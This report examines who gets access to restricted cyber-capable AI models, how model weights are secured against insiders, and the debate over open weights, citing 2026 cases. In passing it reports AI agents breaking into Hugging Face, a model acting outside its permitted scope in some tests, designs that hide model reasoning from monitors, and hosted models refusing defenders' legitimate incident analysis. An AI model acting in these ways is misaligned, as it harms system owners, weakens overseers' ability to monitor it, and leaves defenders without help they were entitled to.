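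The last row of the table is also relevant to the argument about small defenders. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) lists consultancies and security companies, including Accenture, IBM and NCC Group, that can use Daybreak models on their clients' behalf. A small hospital that hires one of them benefits from the model without needing an account or anyone who knows how to use it. If that works well, it weakens the case for verifying every hospital directly. This arrangement helps volunteers less, because they have no budget for consultants. Anthropic (2026) has offered free scans to open-source projects, partly because their maintainers are short of resources.

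### What an identity check leaves open

A passport check can establish who somebody is, and a business registration and a client reference can help establish where they work and what they do. None of these shows what the person intends, who else is paying them, or who will use the account after they log in. A bribed employee at a respectable security firm would pass all of these checks, because the firm and the name are real. False identities might pass too, since North Korean IT workers have used them to get jobs at American companies.

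The checks deter many ordinary criminals, because somebody who has shown a provider their passport knows that the police may come looking for them. They deter an intelligence officer in another country much less, particularly if the name on the account belongs to somebody else. A state can also afford to set up or buy a company that meets published criteria. Objective criteria are fairer to honest applicants than private judgement, but a patient attacker can use them to work out what to prepare.

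OpenAI and Anthropic monitor accounts as well as verifying users' identities, and OpenAI has added more frequent checks when GPT-6 Cyber receives a high-risk request. Suppose that 10 of 10,000 verified users are working for an attacker, and that a monitoring system flags 90% of them and 1% of the honest users. It would flag 9 attackers and about 100 honest users, so only about 8% of the flagged users would be attackers. A team could easily review 109 accounts, but it would be harder to tell the attackers from the honest users.

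The consent of the target's owner often separates a permitted attack from a criminal one. OpenAI acknowledged in May that wider access would require more confidence about which systems users were targeting and whether they had permission. Anthropic asks in-house red teams to confirm that somebody with authority over the systems approves each test in advance, but a dishonest team can falsely confirm this. A provider could ask for proof, much as companies that issue website certificates ask applicants to show that they control the site. Such proof wouldn't be enough for free software, because anyone may search its code for flaws. In that case, legitimate use depends on whether the finder reports the flaw or exploits it, which may happen long after the conversation with the model has ended.

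Account security measures protect against stolen credentials. A hardware key makes a stolen password much less useful. Anthropic also limits how long an API key (the code a program uses to connect to a model) can last, so a copied one soon stops working. Neither measure prevents an account holder from lending a colleague the key or making requests for somebody else. Some plans also make it difficult to limit access. On Anthropic's Team plans, for example, approval applies to every user, including people who do no security work.

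Monitoring is weakest where the provider keeps no records, as with the organisations that Anthropic exempts from data retention. Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service, doesn't yet support human review of automated alarms, and only exempt organisations can join through it for now. Even if these organisations are careful, a bribed employee at one of them would leave no stored conversation for Anthropic to investigate. The provider can revoke an account at any time, but it has to discover the problem first. Anthropic plans to let eligible companies keep the data in cloud systems they control, with safeguards against misuse.

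Verifying a user's identity does not prevent a model from acting in ways that an honest user didn't intend. OpenAI warns that models with fewer safeguards carry a risk of misalignment, meaning they may act against their users' or developers' intentions. In the company's tests, GPT-6 Cyber left systems outside its permitted scope alone in 99.93% of cases without extra instructions, and in all cases with them.

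The arrangement also depends on the people who approve applications. Anthropic's help page says that Red Team reviews are taking longer than the two-week target because of high demand. A hurried reviewer might accept weak evidence, and one working for an attacker could approve an entire fake team.

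## The view that staff and model weights must be secured first

Some people want developers to secure their staff and model weights before putting much effort into deciding which hospitals and testing firms may log in. Their reason is that rules about customers apply only to people who ask for access. A foreign intelligence service that gets the weights from an employee doesn't need to apply, and it has no account for the developer to close.

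Stealing weights is also much cheaper than training a model. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, RAND (2024) cites estimates of $78 million to train GPT-4 and nearly $200 million to train Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief pays only to run the model. *AI Security Priorities* warns that one compromised insider could steal years of research in minutes.

This view puts security first partly because some protections for model weights take years to build, while a developer can tighten its customer rules in a few days. A developer that waits until a model is clearly dangerous will have to protect it with whatever security is already in place.

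### Attackers and Security Levels

RAND's five Security Levels come from interviews with about 30 experts in government, the security industry and AI companies. RAND sorted attackers into five categories by their resources and skill, then listed the minimum protection needed against each. Every level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | What it adds on the personnel side |
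|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Basic security training for new staff, and a log of who opens the weights |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort | Regular training on social engineering, and practice phishing attacks |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Background checks for everyone, limits on how many people have access, and two-person approval for changes to sensitive code |
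| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state hacking groups and intelligence agencies | Closer monitoring of people with direct access to the weights, and occasional integrity tests |
| SL5 | The few operations that the most capable states treat as top priorities | Nobody works with the system alone, and key staff get physical protection |

SL2 does not cover insiders, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks to a system at that level. SL3 is the first level meant to stop them, but it is designed for an employee who has a grudge or a criminal buyer. An employee working for a state may also be able to use that state's hacking tools and money. SL4 is meant to stop institutions that can each run more than 100 operations a year.

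RAND describes the levels below SL5 as likely to stop the attackers they are designed for, but says only that SL5 "could plausibly be claimed" to do so. In 2024 it judged that nobody could yet achieve SL5.

### How an attacker reaches an employee

RAND lists 38 ways to steal weights, and five of them rely on recruiting or pressuring people or organisations. Besides using bribes and threats, an attacker can train somebody to apply for a sensitive job. Training candidates is slow, but many companies look for similar qualifications, so a state can prepare people before it has chosen a target. An attacker can also get executives to approve access, or gain leverage over the company itself, for instance by investing in it, which is why Security Level 4 (SL4) includes vetting investors.

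Attackers don't have to reveal who they are. An employee who would refuse to help a foreign government might help somebody who seems to share her belief that the company should be more open, or that AI development should slow down. She might also agree to a small favour, such as copying one file, and the person who asked for it might then threaten to report her. A company can't rely on loyalty alone, because an employee may think she is doing the right thing.

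The experts RAND interviewed in 2024 generally agreed that insiders were a significant risk, but differed widely on how feasible these particular methods were. The experts it consulted for its 2026 study of protecting know-how rated human methods highly feasible for all five categories of attacker, including amateurs, who may only need to overhear a careless conversation.

### Making one employee insufficient

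Many of the SL3 measures are meant to keep the weights out of an attacker's hands even if the attacker recruits an employee. RAND would let at most 100 people run their own code on the weights through a connection that limits how much data comes out. At most 50 could work with the weights directly on an isolated network, and at most 20 could make copies. Each full copy would need approval from several people, including a senior executive.

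If each employee has a 1% chance of helping an attacker, as in the illustration for Glasswing's partners, and 100 employees can each copy the weights alone, there is a 63% chance that at least one will help. With 20 employees the chance falls to 18%, and if two of the 20 have to cooperate to copy the weights, it falls to under 2%. The real risk in the two-person case would be higher than calculated, because a corrupt employee might recruit a colleague or find one who approves requests without reading them.

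The limit on data works similarly. RAND suggests that each researcher might take 1 gigabyte of results a month from the secure server. At that rate, one researcher would need about 83 years to copy a 1-terabyte model. But a compressed or partial copy may work nearly as well, so RAND advises developers to assume that a thief needs no more than a tenth of the data. One researcher could take that much in about eight years, and an attacker who controlled 50 such accounts could take it in two months. Developers therefore have to limit both the number of accounts and the data each can take.

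These measures can conflict with how developers sell their models. SL3 allows a developer to store weights in a specially protected part of a cloud, but no third-party service may access them. RAND suspects that standard cloud services can't meet SL4, although a more specialised service might. Anthropic's use of three large clouds makes its restricted models easier for defenders to reach but gives the company more places to secure.

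### Where developers stand

In July 2026, *AI Security Priorities* estimated that AI developers could reach SL3 in about a year and SL4 in two to three years with private investment. It estimated that SL5 would take at least five years and require active help from national security agencies. These figures imply that developers generally had not yet reached SL3, the first level meant to stop insiders. Anthropic's statement in February that its security standard did not cover sophisticated insiders is consistent with this.

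The estimate rests on expert judgement and covers developers as a group, so some companies may be well ahead of others. Some of the paper's authors work for Irregular, which sells security testing and audits to AI developers, and the paper discloses that Irregular could profit from the recommendations. RAND had independent reviewers check the paper for bias.

Outsiders also lack an agreed way to check a developer's security. The experts consulted for the paper ranked developing methods for auditing AI companies and systems as their seventh most important priority. Until such methods exist, outsiders must rely mostly on a company's own claim that it has reached SL3.

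### Clearance-like vetting

A standard commercial background check typically covers criminal records and past employment. *AI Security Priorities* argues that this misses what a foreign intelligence service would look for, such as money troubles that expose employees to blackmail, contacts with foreign intelligence, or other reasons they might give in to pressure.

The US government vets people much more thoroughly before giving them access to secrets. Investigators examine applicants' finances, foreign contacts and travel, drug and alcohol use, mental health treatment and social media. Applicants give fingerprints and may have to take a polygraph test, and lying during the process can be a crime.

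The paper proposes two ways to bring some of this into AI companies. The government could extend formal security clearances to researchers in sensitive jobs, or investigators could run selected checks, such as for links to foreign intelligence, without granting a clearance. Under either approach, employees would need higher approval for more sensitive systems. The company would repeat the checks periodically and whenever an employee's access changed significantly. Cleared staff could also receive classified warnings about the groups trying to recruit them.

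The paper acknowledges that some parts of the government's process may not suit unclassified private work. Lawmakers would also have to decide which companies the rules covered and how to enforce them. The experts ranked enhanced vetting tenth for cost-effectiveness and left it out of their ten most important priorities. Those priorities did include two hardware protections for weights: running models inside sealed areas of a chip, and building tamper-resistant modules to hold the weights. This ranking seems sensible for weights because hardware limits work whether or not an employee is honest, but they do less to protect know-how.

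Vetting also fails sometimes. Ana Montes spied for Cuba from inside US intelligence for well over a decade, and Robert Hanssen spied from inside the FBI. Their employers vetted staff far more thoroughly than most technology companies do.

### What stricter security costs

Many researchers need access to models because they change them constantly. Some of the experts RAND interviewed thought weights could be secure only if at most a few dozen people had access, while others considered cutting access that far unnecessary or impractical. The experts also disagreed about limits on data leaving the system. Some thought the limits would hardly affect legitimate work, while others expected severe disruption for little benefit.

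Securing the weights would make some safety research harder. Popular tools for interpretability, the study of how a model works internally, give researchers full access to the weights, which RAND's SL3 rules would forbid. RAND proposes building narrower tools or letting researchers use the existing ones on an isolated network. Either could preserve much of the work, but someone has to build the narrower tools, and an isolated network is harder to expand.

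Protecting know-how would disrupt daily work even more. The higher levels of RAND's 2026 framework restrict researchers' travel and communication and divide projects so that fewer people know the whole design. Researchers would find it harder to learn from each other's mistakes. *AI Security Priorities* also warns that overly strict personnel rules could slow research and put off talented applicants.

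Questions about foreign contacts would most affect employees who grew up abroad or have family there. An engineer could lose interesting work because of where a relative lives, even if nobody has ever approached either of them. The US order in June went further by barring all of Anthropic's foreign employees from two of the company's models, regardless of their records.

Supporters of vetting can reply that they want to assess the whole person, including her finances and conduct, rather than her nationality. That would be fairer than a ban by nationality, and probably more effective, since Montes and Hanssen were both American. But a reviewer could still deny someone access because of her foreign relatives, so employees would need to know why they had lost access and be able to appeal.

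### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

Strict security can also make employees afraid to raise concerns. OpenAI dismissed Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang on 1 October 2026, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. The company accused them of mishandling sensitive information, not of working for a competitor or a foreign state.

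The most detailed account is *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times. The three had worried that new designs would hide more of a model's reasoning. Many current models write out their steps before answering, and researchers read these steps to look for misbehaviour. Balesni wrote a proposal for companies to avoid designs that would prevent this. He said he had OpenAI's permission to discuss it with Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher outside the company, and removed company secrets before sharing it.

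Korbak had a separate reason to talk to outsiders. In July, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI brought in METR to investigate. Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for this work, and METR had hired Greenblatt to help analyse the records. Korbak said they communicated through OpenAI's messaging system and through Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

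On 1 September a news site, The Information, reported that GPT-6 Astra used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its reasoning. OpenAI began looking for the source of the leak. Its security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones and found that some had set Signal chats to delete messages automatically. About a week later, OpenAI dismissed all three.

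OpenAI first said an investigation had confirmed that three researchers it had fired handled information outside company procedures, according to The Standard's *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info*. After the researchers published a letter about their dismissal, the company said its decision was "not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. A spokeswoman told the Journal that OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals.

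All three deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company, and they say OpenAI never explained in writing what they had mishandled. In a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak wrote that the company told him it was firing him for how he communicated with METR, although "talking to METR was my job". He believes the real reason was his warnings about losing the ability to monitor models. Greenblatt denies giving confidential information to The Information.

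Wang gave a different account, saying OpenAI told her it was dismissing her for repeatedly opening an executive's email. She said she had asked the company nearly a year earlier to remove her access to it, and that she had reported opening a sensitive message by mistake. OpenAI said it had no problem with the access itself. If Wang is right about her request, the company had neglected the basic SL1 measure of giving people only the access they need.

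Outsiders can't easily judge who is right, because OpenAI has alleged a "pattern of misconduct" without publishing the details, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*. The deleted messages don't help either side. Korbak calls disappearing messages a basic security practice, and they protect a conversation if somebody steals the phone, but they also destroy records that could show whether an employee leaked anything. OpenAI had a legitimate interest in protecting its designs. Its security staff also had reason to examine private channels, since an attacker can pose as somebody who shares an employee's concerns, but none of this shows that the three researchers did anything wrong.

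The effect on other staff depends only partly on who is right. Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to outside groups or raise safety concerns. That fear could weaken security too, because companies rely on employees to report suspicious behaviour. RAND cites a Pentagon report which found that in almost 40% of cases where employees were convicted of taking data, other people had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest. Employees who fear the security team may not report such behaviour, and may also hide a mistake they have made or a threat they have received.

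Korbak wants companies to set clear rules for how staff may deal with auditors. Anthropic has partly done this in a new agreement that gives METR's staff access similar to that of its own employees. It told its employees to share information with METR except in certain categories, including model architectures, which it considers especially likely to leak. The agreement gives an attacker more people to approach, but Anthropic's employees know in advance that they may not discuss the model's design.

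## The view that withholding a model mainly delays defenders

A foreign intelligence service that can't get an account on a restricted model has other ways to get a similar ability. It can steal the weights, buy access through a middleman, train an imitation on a hosted model's answers, or use a rival's model. A state with enough chips and engineers can also build its own. A small hospital or a volunteer who maintains free software can do almost none of this. If there is no cheap, legal substitute, the intelligence service may have a similar ability long before they do.

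People who hold this view conclude that restricting a model can hold back defenders more than attackers. Some want developers to publish the weights of capable models, while others only want more people to have hosted access.

### Calls for openness after Mythos and Astra

Two weeks after Project Glasswing began, Hugging Face's *AI and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026) argued that open models narrow the gap with attackers by "giving defenders access to the same class of capabilities attackers can reach for". The company credited Mythos' results to the whole system around the model, including its tools and computing power. It expected others to build comparable systems, perhaps with smaller models.

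*Model Panic*, from the American think tank R Street Institute, contends that similar capabilities were already available outside Glasswing, whose "perimeter only controlled access to a specific model". It reports that two security firms, Vidoc and Aisle, got comparable results on the same code with older open-weight models. But Mythos had already found flaws in that code, so the firms had a better idea of where to look than somebody starting from scratch.

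In its July open letter against banning open weights, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), Nvidia wrote that when attackers use advanced AI, "defenders need access to models with comparable capabilities". CrowdStrike, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation were among the first 25 signatories. Like Nvidia, they were Glasswing launch partners, so they were asking for other defenders to have something like what they already had. According to Perrigo's *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* (2026), OpenAI and Google signed later but Anthropic did not.

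In September, after OpenAI limited Astra's full security abilities to a small group, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, argued at the UN Security Council for open AI. Goodtech's *« Le danger, c'est l'asymétrie »* ("The danger is asymmetry", 2026) takes its title from his warning.

More than 100 security leaders made a narrower argument in June, when the US order led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5. They signed a letter led by Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, asking the US government to let Anthropic restore its hosted models, which is a much smaller request than publishing the weights. SC Media's *100-plus cyber leaders, experts urge feds not to block Fable access* quotes the letter as calling Mythos-class models "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws. The signatories also thought the Chinese government probably had private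 models better than the published ones.

The Next Web contrasts Anthropic's refusal to sign Nvidia's letter with its claim in June that other models already had the ability that prompted the order. The two positions are compatible, because a company can think that switching off a monitored model achieves little and still worry about a model that nobody can monitor.

Both sides also have money at stake. Nvidia sells the chips that run open models, while OpenAI considers defensive security sales a critical source of revenue, according to Fortune (2026). A developer earns money from controlled access whether or not the restriction gives defenders extra time.

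### The models that refused to help Hugging Face

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) reports that after the July break-in, Hugging Face's security team had more than 17,000 recorded attacker events to analyse. The team first tried leading models hosted by commercial providers, but they refused because the records contained real attack commands and exploit code. It finished the work on its own machines with GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Running the model locally also kept sensitive evidence away from outside providers.

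Hugging Face didn't name the providers in its incident report, but The Indian Express' *After Hugging Face was attacked by AI agents* says the company's engineers first tried Anthropic's AI. In a later blog post quoted in Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026), Nvidia used a similar example and said that defenders who can't run advanced AI themselves are "constrained at exactly the moment speed matters most".

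The case is good evidence that filters can obstruct defenders during an attack, but weaker evidence for publishing the weights of the strongest models. The team managed with a model that was already public, and an account with fewer refusals might also have worked. Hugging Face recommended that hosted models keep their safeguards and that defenders have a vetted model ready on their own machines. Commey suggests that critical organisations could hold such a model privately, or that providers could offer an emergency mode to responders they have already identified.

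### Who finds a substitute first

Commey turned the argument about delay into a mathematical model with three groups. Sophisticated adversaries, such as states and organised criminal groups, can look for substitutes when a developer restricts its AI model. Opportunistic adversaries have few resources and mostly depend on what is cheap and public. Distributed defenders are the many maintainers and organisations that protect software and networks.

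Commey assumes that sophisticated attackers and defenders each find an adequate substitute for the withheld model at a random time. What counts as adequate depends on the task, because a model that can find flaws may be unable to carry out a whole attack. Each group's rate is λ per year, so its average wait is 1/λ years. Commey's illustrative rates are 0.95 for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for defenders, so they wait an average of about 13 and 17 months, respectively.

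A group's rate is the sum of the rates for its separate routes. In an invented example, the attackers' rate of 0.95 consists of 0.30 from theft, 0.25 from access bought through middlemen and 0.40 from rival models. A developer that made theft impossible would cut the total to 0.65, below the defenders' 0.70. Better security for weights could therefore weaken the case for publishing them.

Commey's first result is that restriction favours sophisticated attackers exactly when their rate exceeds the defenders' rate. He measures this by adding up the time each group has access, giving earlier access more weight. With his rates and a discount rate of 35% a year, restriction leaves attackers with 73% of the access that immediate release would give them and defenders with 67%, a fairly small advantage for attackers.

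He also calculates how much ability an immediate release would add by a given date. The chance that a group still has no substitute after *t* years is e^(−λt), and release adds ability only in that case. If the model is equally useful to everyone, and 1.0 stands for its full usefulness, the results after one year are:

| Group | Rate | Chance of already having a substitute | Ability that release adds |
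|---|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated attackers | 0.95 | 61% | e^(−0.95), about 0.39 |
| Defenders | 0.70 | 50% | e^(−0.70), about 0.50 |
| Opportunists | Near 0 | Near 0% | Nearly 1.0 |

Defenders gain more than sophisticated attackers, as supporters of open weights would expect, but opportunists gain about twice as much as defenders. These figures measure added ability, not how many opportunists there are, how much damage each would do, or how much damage a better-equipped defender would prevent.

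Sophisticated attackers can also gain more than defenders. With these rates, they do if the model is at least 29% more useful to them. In Commey's baseline it is about 16% more useful to them, so defenders still gain slightly more. Defenders might also find substitutes faster than attackers do. If the defenders' rate were 1.5 and the attackers' 0.2, release would add 0.22 to defenders and 0.82 to attackers. A verification programme that quickly admitted most defenders would similarly weaken the argument, since they would no longer need a substitute.

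The argument for release is stronger if a state already has an adequate substitute, as the signatories of the June letter suspected China did, because restriction then takes nothing away from that state. A developer would still have to weigh what defenders lose from restriction against the risk of misuse by everyone else.

### Comparing four release policies

To compare whole policies, Commey adds other benefits and drawbacks to the model. Wider access brings general benefits, such as privacy and competition, but also more opportunistic misuse. Safeguards deter some of that misuse but slow honest users. Publishing weights also carries a one-time penalty in the model because nobody can recall them.

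With Commey's baseline numbers, the best policy is to give chosen defenders the model for 1.72 years and then publish it. Publishing it immediately with safeguards is a close second, and controlled access is well behind. Commey warns against treating the 1.72 years as advice, since the figure is close to the two-year limit he imposed. But sophisticated attackers find substitutes faster than defenders do in this baseline, and immediate release still isn't the best policy, so faster attackers alone are not enough to justify it.

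He then varied 13 of the inputs together, in 2,048 combinations, and recorded which policy did best in each.

| Policy | Who gets the model | Share of settings in which it was best |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguarded open weights | Anyone can download it, with default safeguards | 43.6% |
| Defender-first period | Chosen defenders at first, then everyone | 31.3% |
| Controlled access | Approved users, through hosted or otherwise restricted access | 18.3% |
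| Minimally restricted open weights | Anyone can download it, with few safeguards | 6.8% |

The 43.6% in the first row is a share of Commey's settings, not the probability that developers should publish their weights. He chose the range for each input and spread the settings across those ranges, without estimating how likely each setting is in the real world. If he had allowed for more severe misuse, for example, he would have added settings that favour restriction without making severe misuse any more likely.

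He tested this by changing the ranges. Controlled access was best in only 7.7% of settings when he narrowed the ranges and in 32.3% when he widened them. With the wide ranges, safeguarded open weights led by about one percentage point. He also assumed that open release brings larger general benefits than controlled access, and varied only the size of the difference. A reader who doubts that assumption has little reason to accept the ranking.

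The effect of each input on the results is more informative than the overall shares. Controlled access was best in 2.5% of settings in the lowest quarter of the range for opportunistic misuse and 38.2% in the highest. The speed of sophisticated attackers made less difference. Controlled access was best in 25.3% of settings in the slowest quarter and 12.9% in the fastest. In Commey's model, at least, the number of ordinary criminals a release would help matters more than what China can already do, which public arguments for open weights tend to emphasize.

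### Criminals without a substitute

Supporters of open weights can answer the concern about opportunists by publishing models with safeguards. A state can remove the safeguards, but a casual criminal may not know how or may not bother. Commey assumes in the baseline that safeguards prevent 62% of opportunistic misuse and reduce defenders' benefit by 13%. Nobody has measured either figure for a model like Mythos.

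The 62% figure may be optimistic because only one person has to remove the safeguards and share the altered model. R Street, which favours openness, reports that within weeks of GLM 5.2's release, hackers on Russian-language platforms were discussing how to strip its safety controls.

Hardware is another obstacle for criminals. Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* roughly guesses that a model of Mythos' size would need about 100 high-end chips to run, at around $10,000 a day. Moonshot, the Chinese developer of the open-weight model Kimi K3, recommends at least 64 chips to run it. These costs would stop many opportunists from running their own copies, but also the hospital and the volunteer. Either group could instead use a copy hosted by somebody else, and then the hardware requirements would not stop the criminals.

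Gomes (2026) makes a different argument in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, that policies which only restrict open weights may "reduce visibility without proportionally reducing risk". That is a good reason to offer a monitored alternative, but publishing the strongest weights would also let criminals avoid monitoring.

### A release that nobody can undo

A developer can later loosen restrictions that prove too tight, but it can't take back published weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats this irreversibility as a distinctive risk of open weights, and Nvidia concedes the point in its letter.

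Restriction can also cause permanent losses. For example, a hospital can't recover patient records once criminals have published them. Commey allows for a one-time loss under controlled access, for instance if an attacker compromises the provider. When he raised this loss from the lowest quarter of its range to the highest, the share of settings in which controlled access was best fell from 25.8% to 12.7%.

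Anthropic said in July that it had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. It wants all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, to undergo safety tests before release. It also disputes the claim that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, citing biology as an example. A capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while developing and distributing a defence could take years. A software company can release a fix much faster, so an argument for releasing a model that finds software flaws may not apply to one that helps with dangerous biology.

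Even in software, giving attackers and defenders the same model may be a poor outcome. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Once And Future Fable #5*, calls this "the bad scenario", although he considers it worse if attackers have the better model. He wants policy to keep defenders ahead. Supporters of open weights would reply that a lead over ordinary criminals does little to protect a hospital from an attack by a state.

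### Defenders who cannot use what they receive

Access to a model is only the first step in repairing software. Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, supports wide access to Mythos, which helped the Firefox team fix 271 bugs in a single release. But in *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, he reports that by late May Anthropic had disclosed 1,596 flaws in open-source projects, of which 97 had patches. He says the scarce resource is "the capacity to triage and patch". More access would help maintainers who have time to write repairs, but could just add to the list of unpatched flaws for those who are overworked.

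Commey studied a related problem, assuming that each group needs time to put a published model to use. With his baseline numbers, immediate safeguarded release beat a defender-first period only when defenders were ready sooner than sophisticated attackers. A hospital with no security engineers probably wouldn't be ready sooner. It could still benefit if volunteers used the model to repair software that the hospital runs, and Commey's results depend heavily on how much protection such people add. Safeguarded open weights were the best option in 26.8% of settings when that contribution was in the lowest quarter of its range, and in 60.4% when it was in the highest quarter.

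## Employees as a route in: recruitment, planted hires and coercion

The developer of a restricted model has to trust its own employees, no matter who else gets access first. The best evidence of how employees break that trust comes from court cases, because prosecutors have to specify dates and files, which the defence can challenge. Few of these cases involve AI companies. In the best documented one, an engineer took secrets about Google's AI infrastructure, not model weights.

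### The course of an insider operation

An attacker who wants a login can target anyone who uses the model, but one who wants the weights must target one of the few people who can copy them. Professional profiles and conference talks often reveal who works on what. A developer can publish less about its staff's roles, and it can divide permissions so that no single employee can give an attacker much access.

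The attacker then approaches an employee or gets his own candidate hired. Saudi Arabia obtained information about its critics from inside Twitter by bribing Ahmad Abouammo, who managed the company's media partnerships in the Middle East. He didn't need to be an engineer, because his job already gave him access to the data. A jury found him guilty of acting as an unregistered foreign agent (SAN, *Former Twitter worker found guilty of spying for Saudi Arabia*), and prosecutors also charged a second former employee (U.S. Department of Justice, *Two Former Twitter Employees And A Saudi National Charged*). Companies try to stop such attackers by checking applicants' identities and backgrounds, training staff to recognise an approach, and requiring them to declare outside work.

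An employee with the right permissions can go straight to the material. Anyone else has to request more access, use a colleague's, or enter a restricted room. Narrow permissions, locks and a requirement for a second person's approval should stop these attempts.

The insider then has to get the material out. Limits on data transfers help protect files, as does software that looks for unusual uploads. Neither protects a conversation that the insider remembers or records, so some companies also search their meeting rooms for hidden microphones.

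The company can discover what an employee is doing at any point, or never. Discovery usually depends on somebody reading the activity logs or a colleague reporting something odd. The company then has to cut off the employee's access and recover his devices, preferably before he knows anyone suspects him.

Someone who coerces an employee, for example by threatening their family, doesn't have to find a person who is greedy or disloyal. Against coercion, a confidential way to ask for help therefore matters more than a background check. Court records are a poor guide to coercion because both the threat and the risk of prosecution give a victim who gives in reason to stay silent.

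### Linwei Ding and Google's data centres

Google hired Linwei Ding in 2019 to work on the software that runs its AI data centres, and the job gave him permission to read confidential designs. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), he uploaded more than 1,000 confidential files to a personal cloud account from 21 May 2022 to 2 May 2023. The department's earlier *Indictment* (2024) put the number at more than 500.

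The files Ding took described Google's own AI chips, its systems built on other companies' chips, a custom network card, and the software that makes thousands of chips work together as a supercomputer. They would have helped somebody build a data centre for training and running large models, but Ding did not take the weights, so nobody could have used the files to run Google's models.

About three weeks after the uploads began, Ding received emails from the head of Rongshu, a young company in Beijing, about a job as its chief technology officer. The salary was about $14,800 a month. He spent five months in China from October 2022 and met investors on Rongshu's behalf. By the end of May 2023 he had founded his own company, Zhisuan. One of its documents mentioned experience with Google's computing platform and added that "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". He did not tell Google about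 either company.

Google first confronted him in December 2023, after it detected a new upload he had made from China. He told an investigator that he wanted the files as evidence of his own work, and on 8 December he signed a statement that he had destroyed all his copies. He didn't mention the earlier files. He resigned on 26 December. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage* describes trial evidence that he downloaded the stolen secrets to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned, which would have been after he signed the statement.

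Around 29 December Google learned that Ding had appeared as Zhisuan's chief executive at an investor conference in Beijing. The company locked his laptop, searched his network history and found the original uploads, the first of which was 19 months old. Ding had a one-way ticket to Beijing for 7 January, and the FBI searched his home the day before.

Google already had most of the ordinary controls:

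| Control | What happened |
|---|---|
| Access only for staff who needed the material | Ding needed it for his job |
| Monitoring of certain data transfers | It did not stop a year of uploads, although Google detected a later one |
| Logs of network activity | They contained the evidence, but Google did not find it until the end of December 2023 |
| Badge records and cameras at entrances | A colleague scanned Ding's badge on three days while he was in China, and Google checked the footage only afterwards |
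| A ban on conflicting outside work | Ding did not disclose his two companies |
| A signed statement that he had deleted his copies | The statement was false |

Ding copied the material into new documents before uploading it, which prosecutors say helped him avoid immediate detection. A colleague also scanned Ding's badge while he was in China. This should have been risky, because Google had an alarm for employees whose badge and network login appeared in different places, and Ding could have triggered it by logging in from China on those days. The colleague told Google that Ding had asked for the scans to make it look as though he was in the office. The colleague may have thought it a harmless favour, but it gave Ding a false record of attendance.

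Google's conduct in the three weeks after 8 December is harder to excuse. By then it knew that Ding had moved confidential files to a personal account, and it could have checked its logs to see whether he had done so before, but it seems to have relied on his word. Searching his upload history would have been a modest response, even though employees sometimes copy their own work for innocent reasons and would resent being treated as thieves. The search would probably have revealed the theft while Ding still worked there and before he made another copy.

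In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. Judge Vince Chhabria overturned the espionage convictions in August. Economic espionage requires proof that the defendant knew or intended that his actions would benefit a foreign government, and Chhabria found too little evidence that Ding did when he took the files. He also found no sign that Ding's colleagues in China had government ties, according to the order quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026). Ding did use China's national AI policies to promote Zhisuan and apply to a Chinese government talent programme, but only after he took the files. The case therefore proves that an employee who wanted to start a business stole trade secrets, but not that a state recruited him.

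On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison and two years of supervised release. Ding must also pay a fine and over $189,000 in restitution. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* puts the fine at $25,000, while Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, puts it at $2,500. Ding's lawyers had asked for three months of home confinement, arguing that publicity and the loss of his career would deter others.

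Sentences for trade-secret theft vary widely. The U.S. Department of Justice reports that Chenguang Gong, an engineer who took more than 3,600 files from a Los Angeles-area company, was sentenced to 46 months in prison after pleading guilty to one count. Some of the files concerned technology for detecting missile launches, so the comparison is rough. But a year in prison may not deter someone who expects to make a fortune, and it matters even less to a foreign state whose recruit takes the risk.

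Chhabria told Ding at sentencing that the theft was "systematic" and "brazen", but in his August ruling he had called it "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. The August description is more worrying for AI developers, because a feeble theft still went unnoticed for 19 months at a company with far more security staff than most of them have. Ding also gave himself away by appearing in public as the head of a rival company, which an intelligence service would have told him not to do.

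### The recording device at OpenAI

In July 2025, OpenAI hired Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer and US permanent resident who had worked at Meta for five years. Prosecutors allege that around 28 September 2026 he hid an audio recorder behind a television in an executive conference room he was not authorized to enter. An OpenAI team that searches for surveillance equipment found the device on 30 September (Forlini, 2026, *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of planting secret recording device*). The FBI arrested Alfozan on 9 October, and OpenAI dismissed him the same day.

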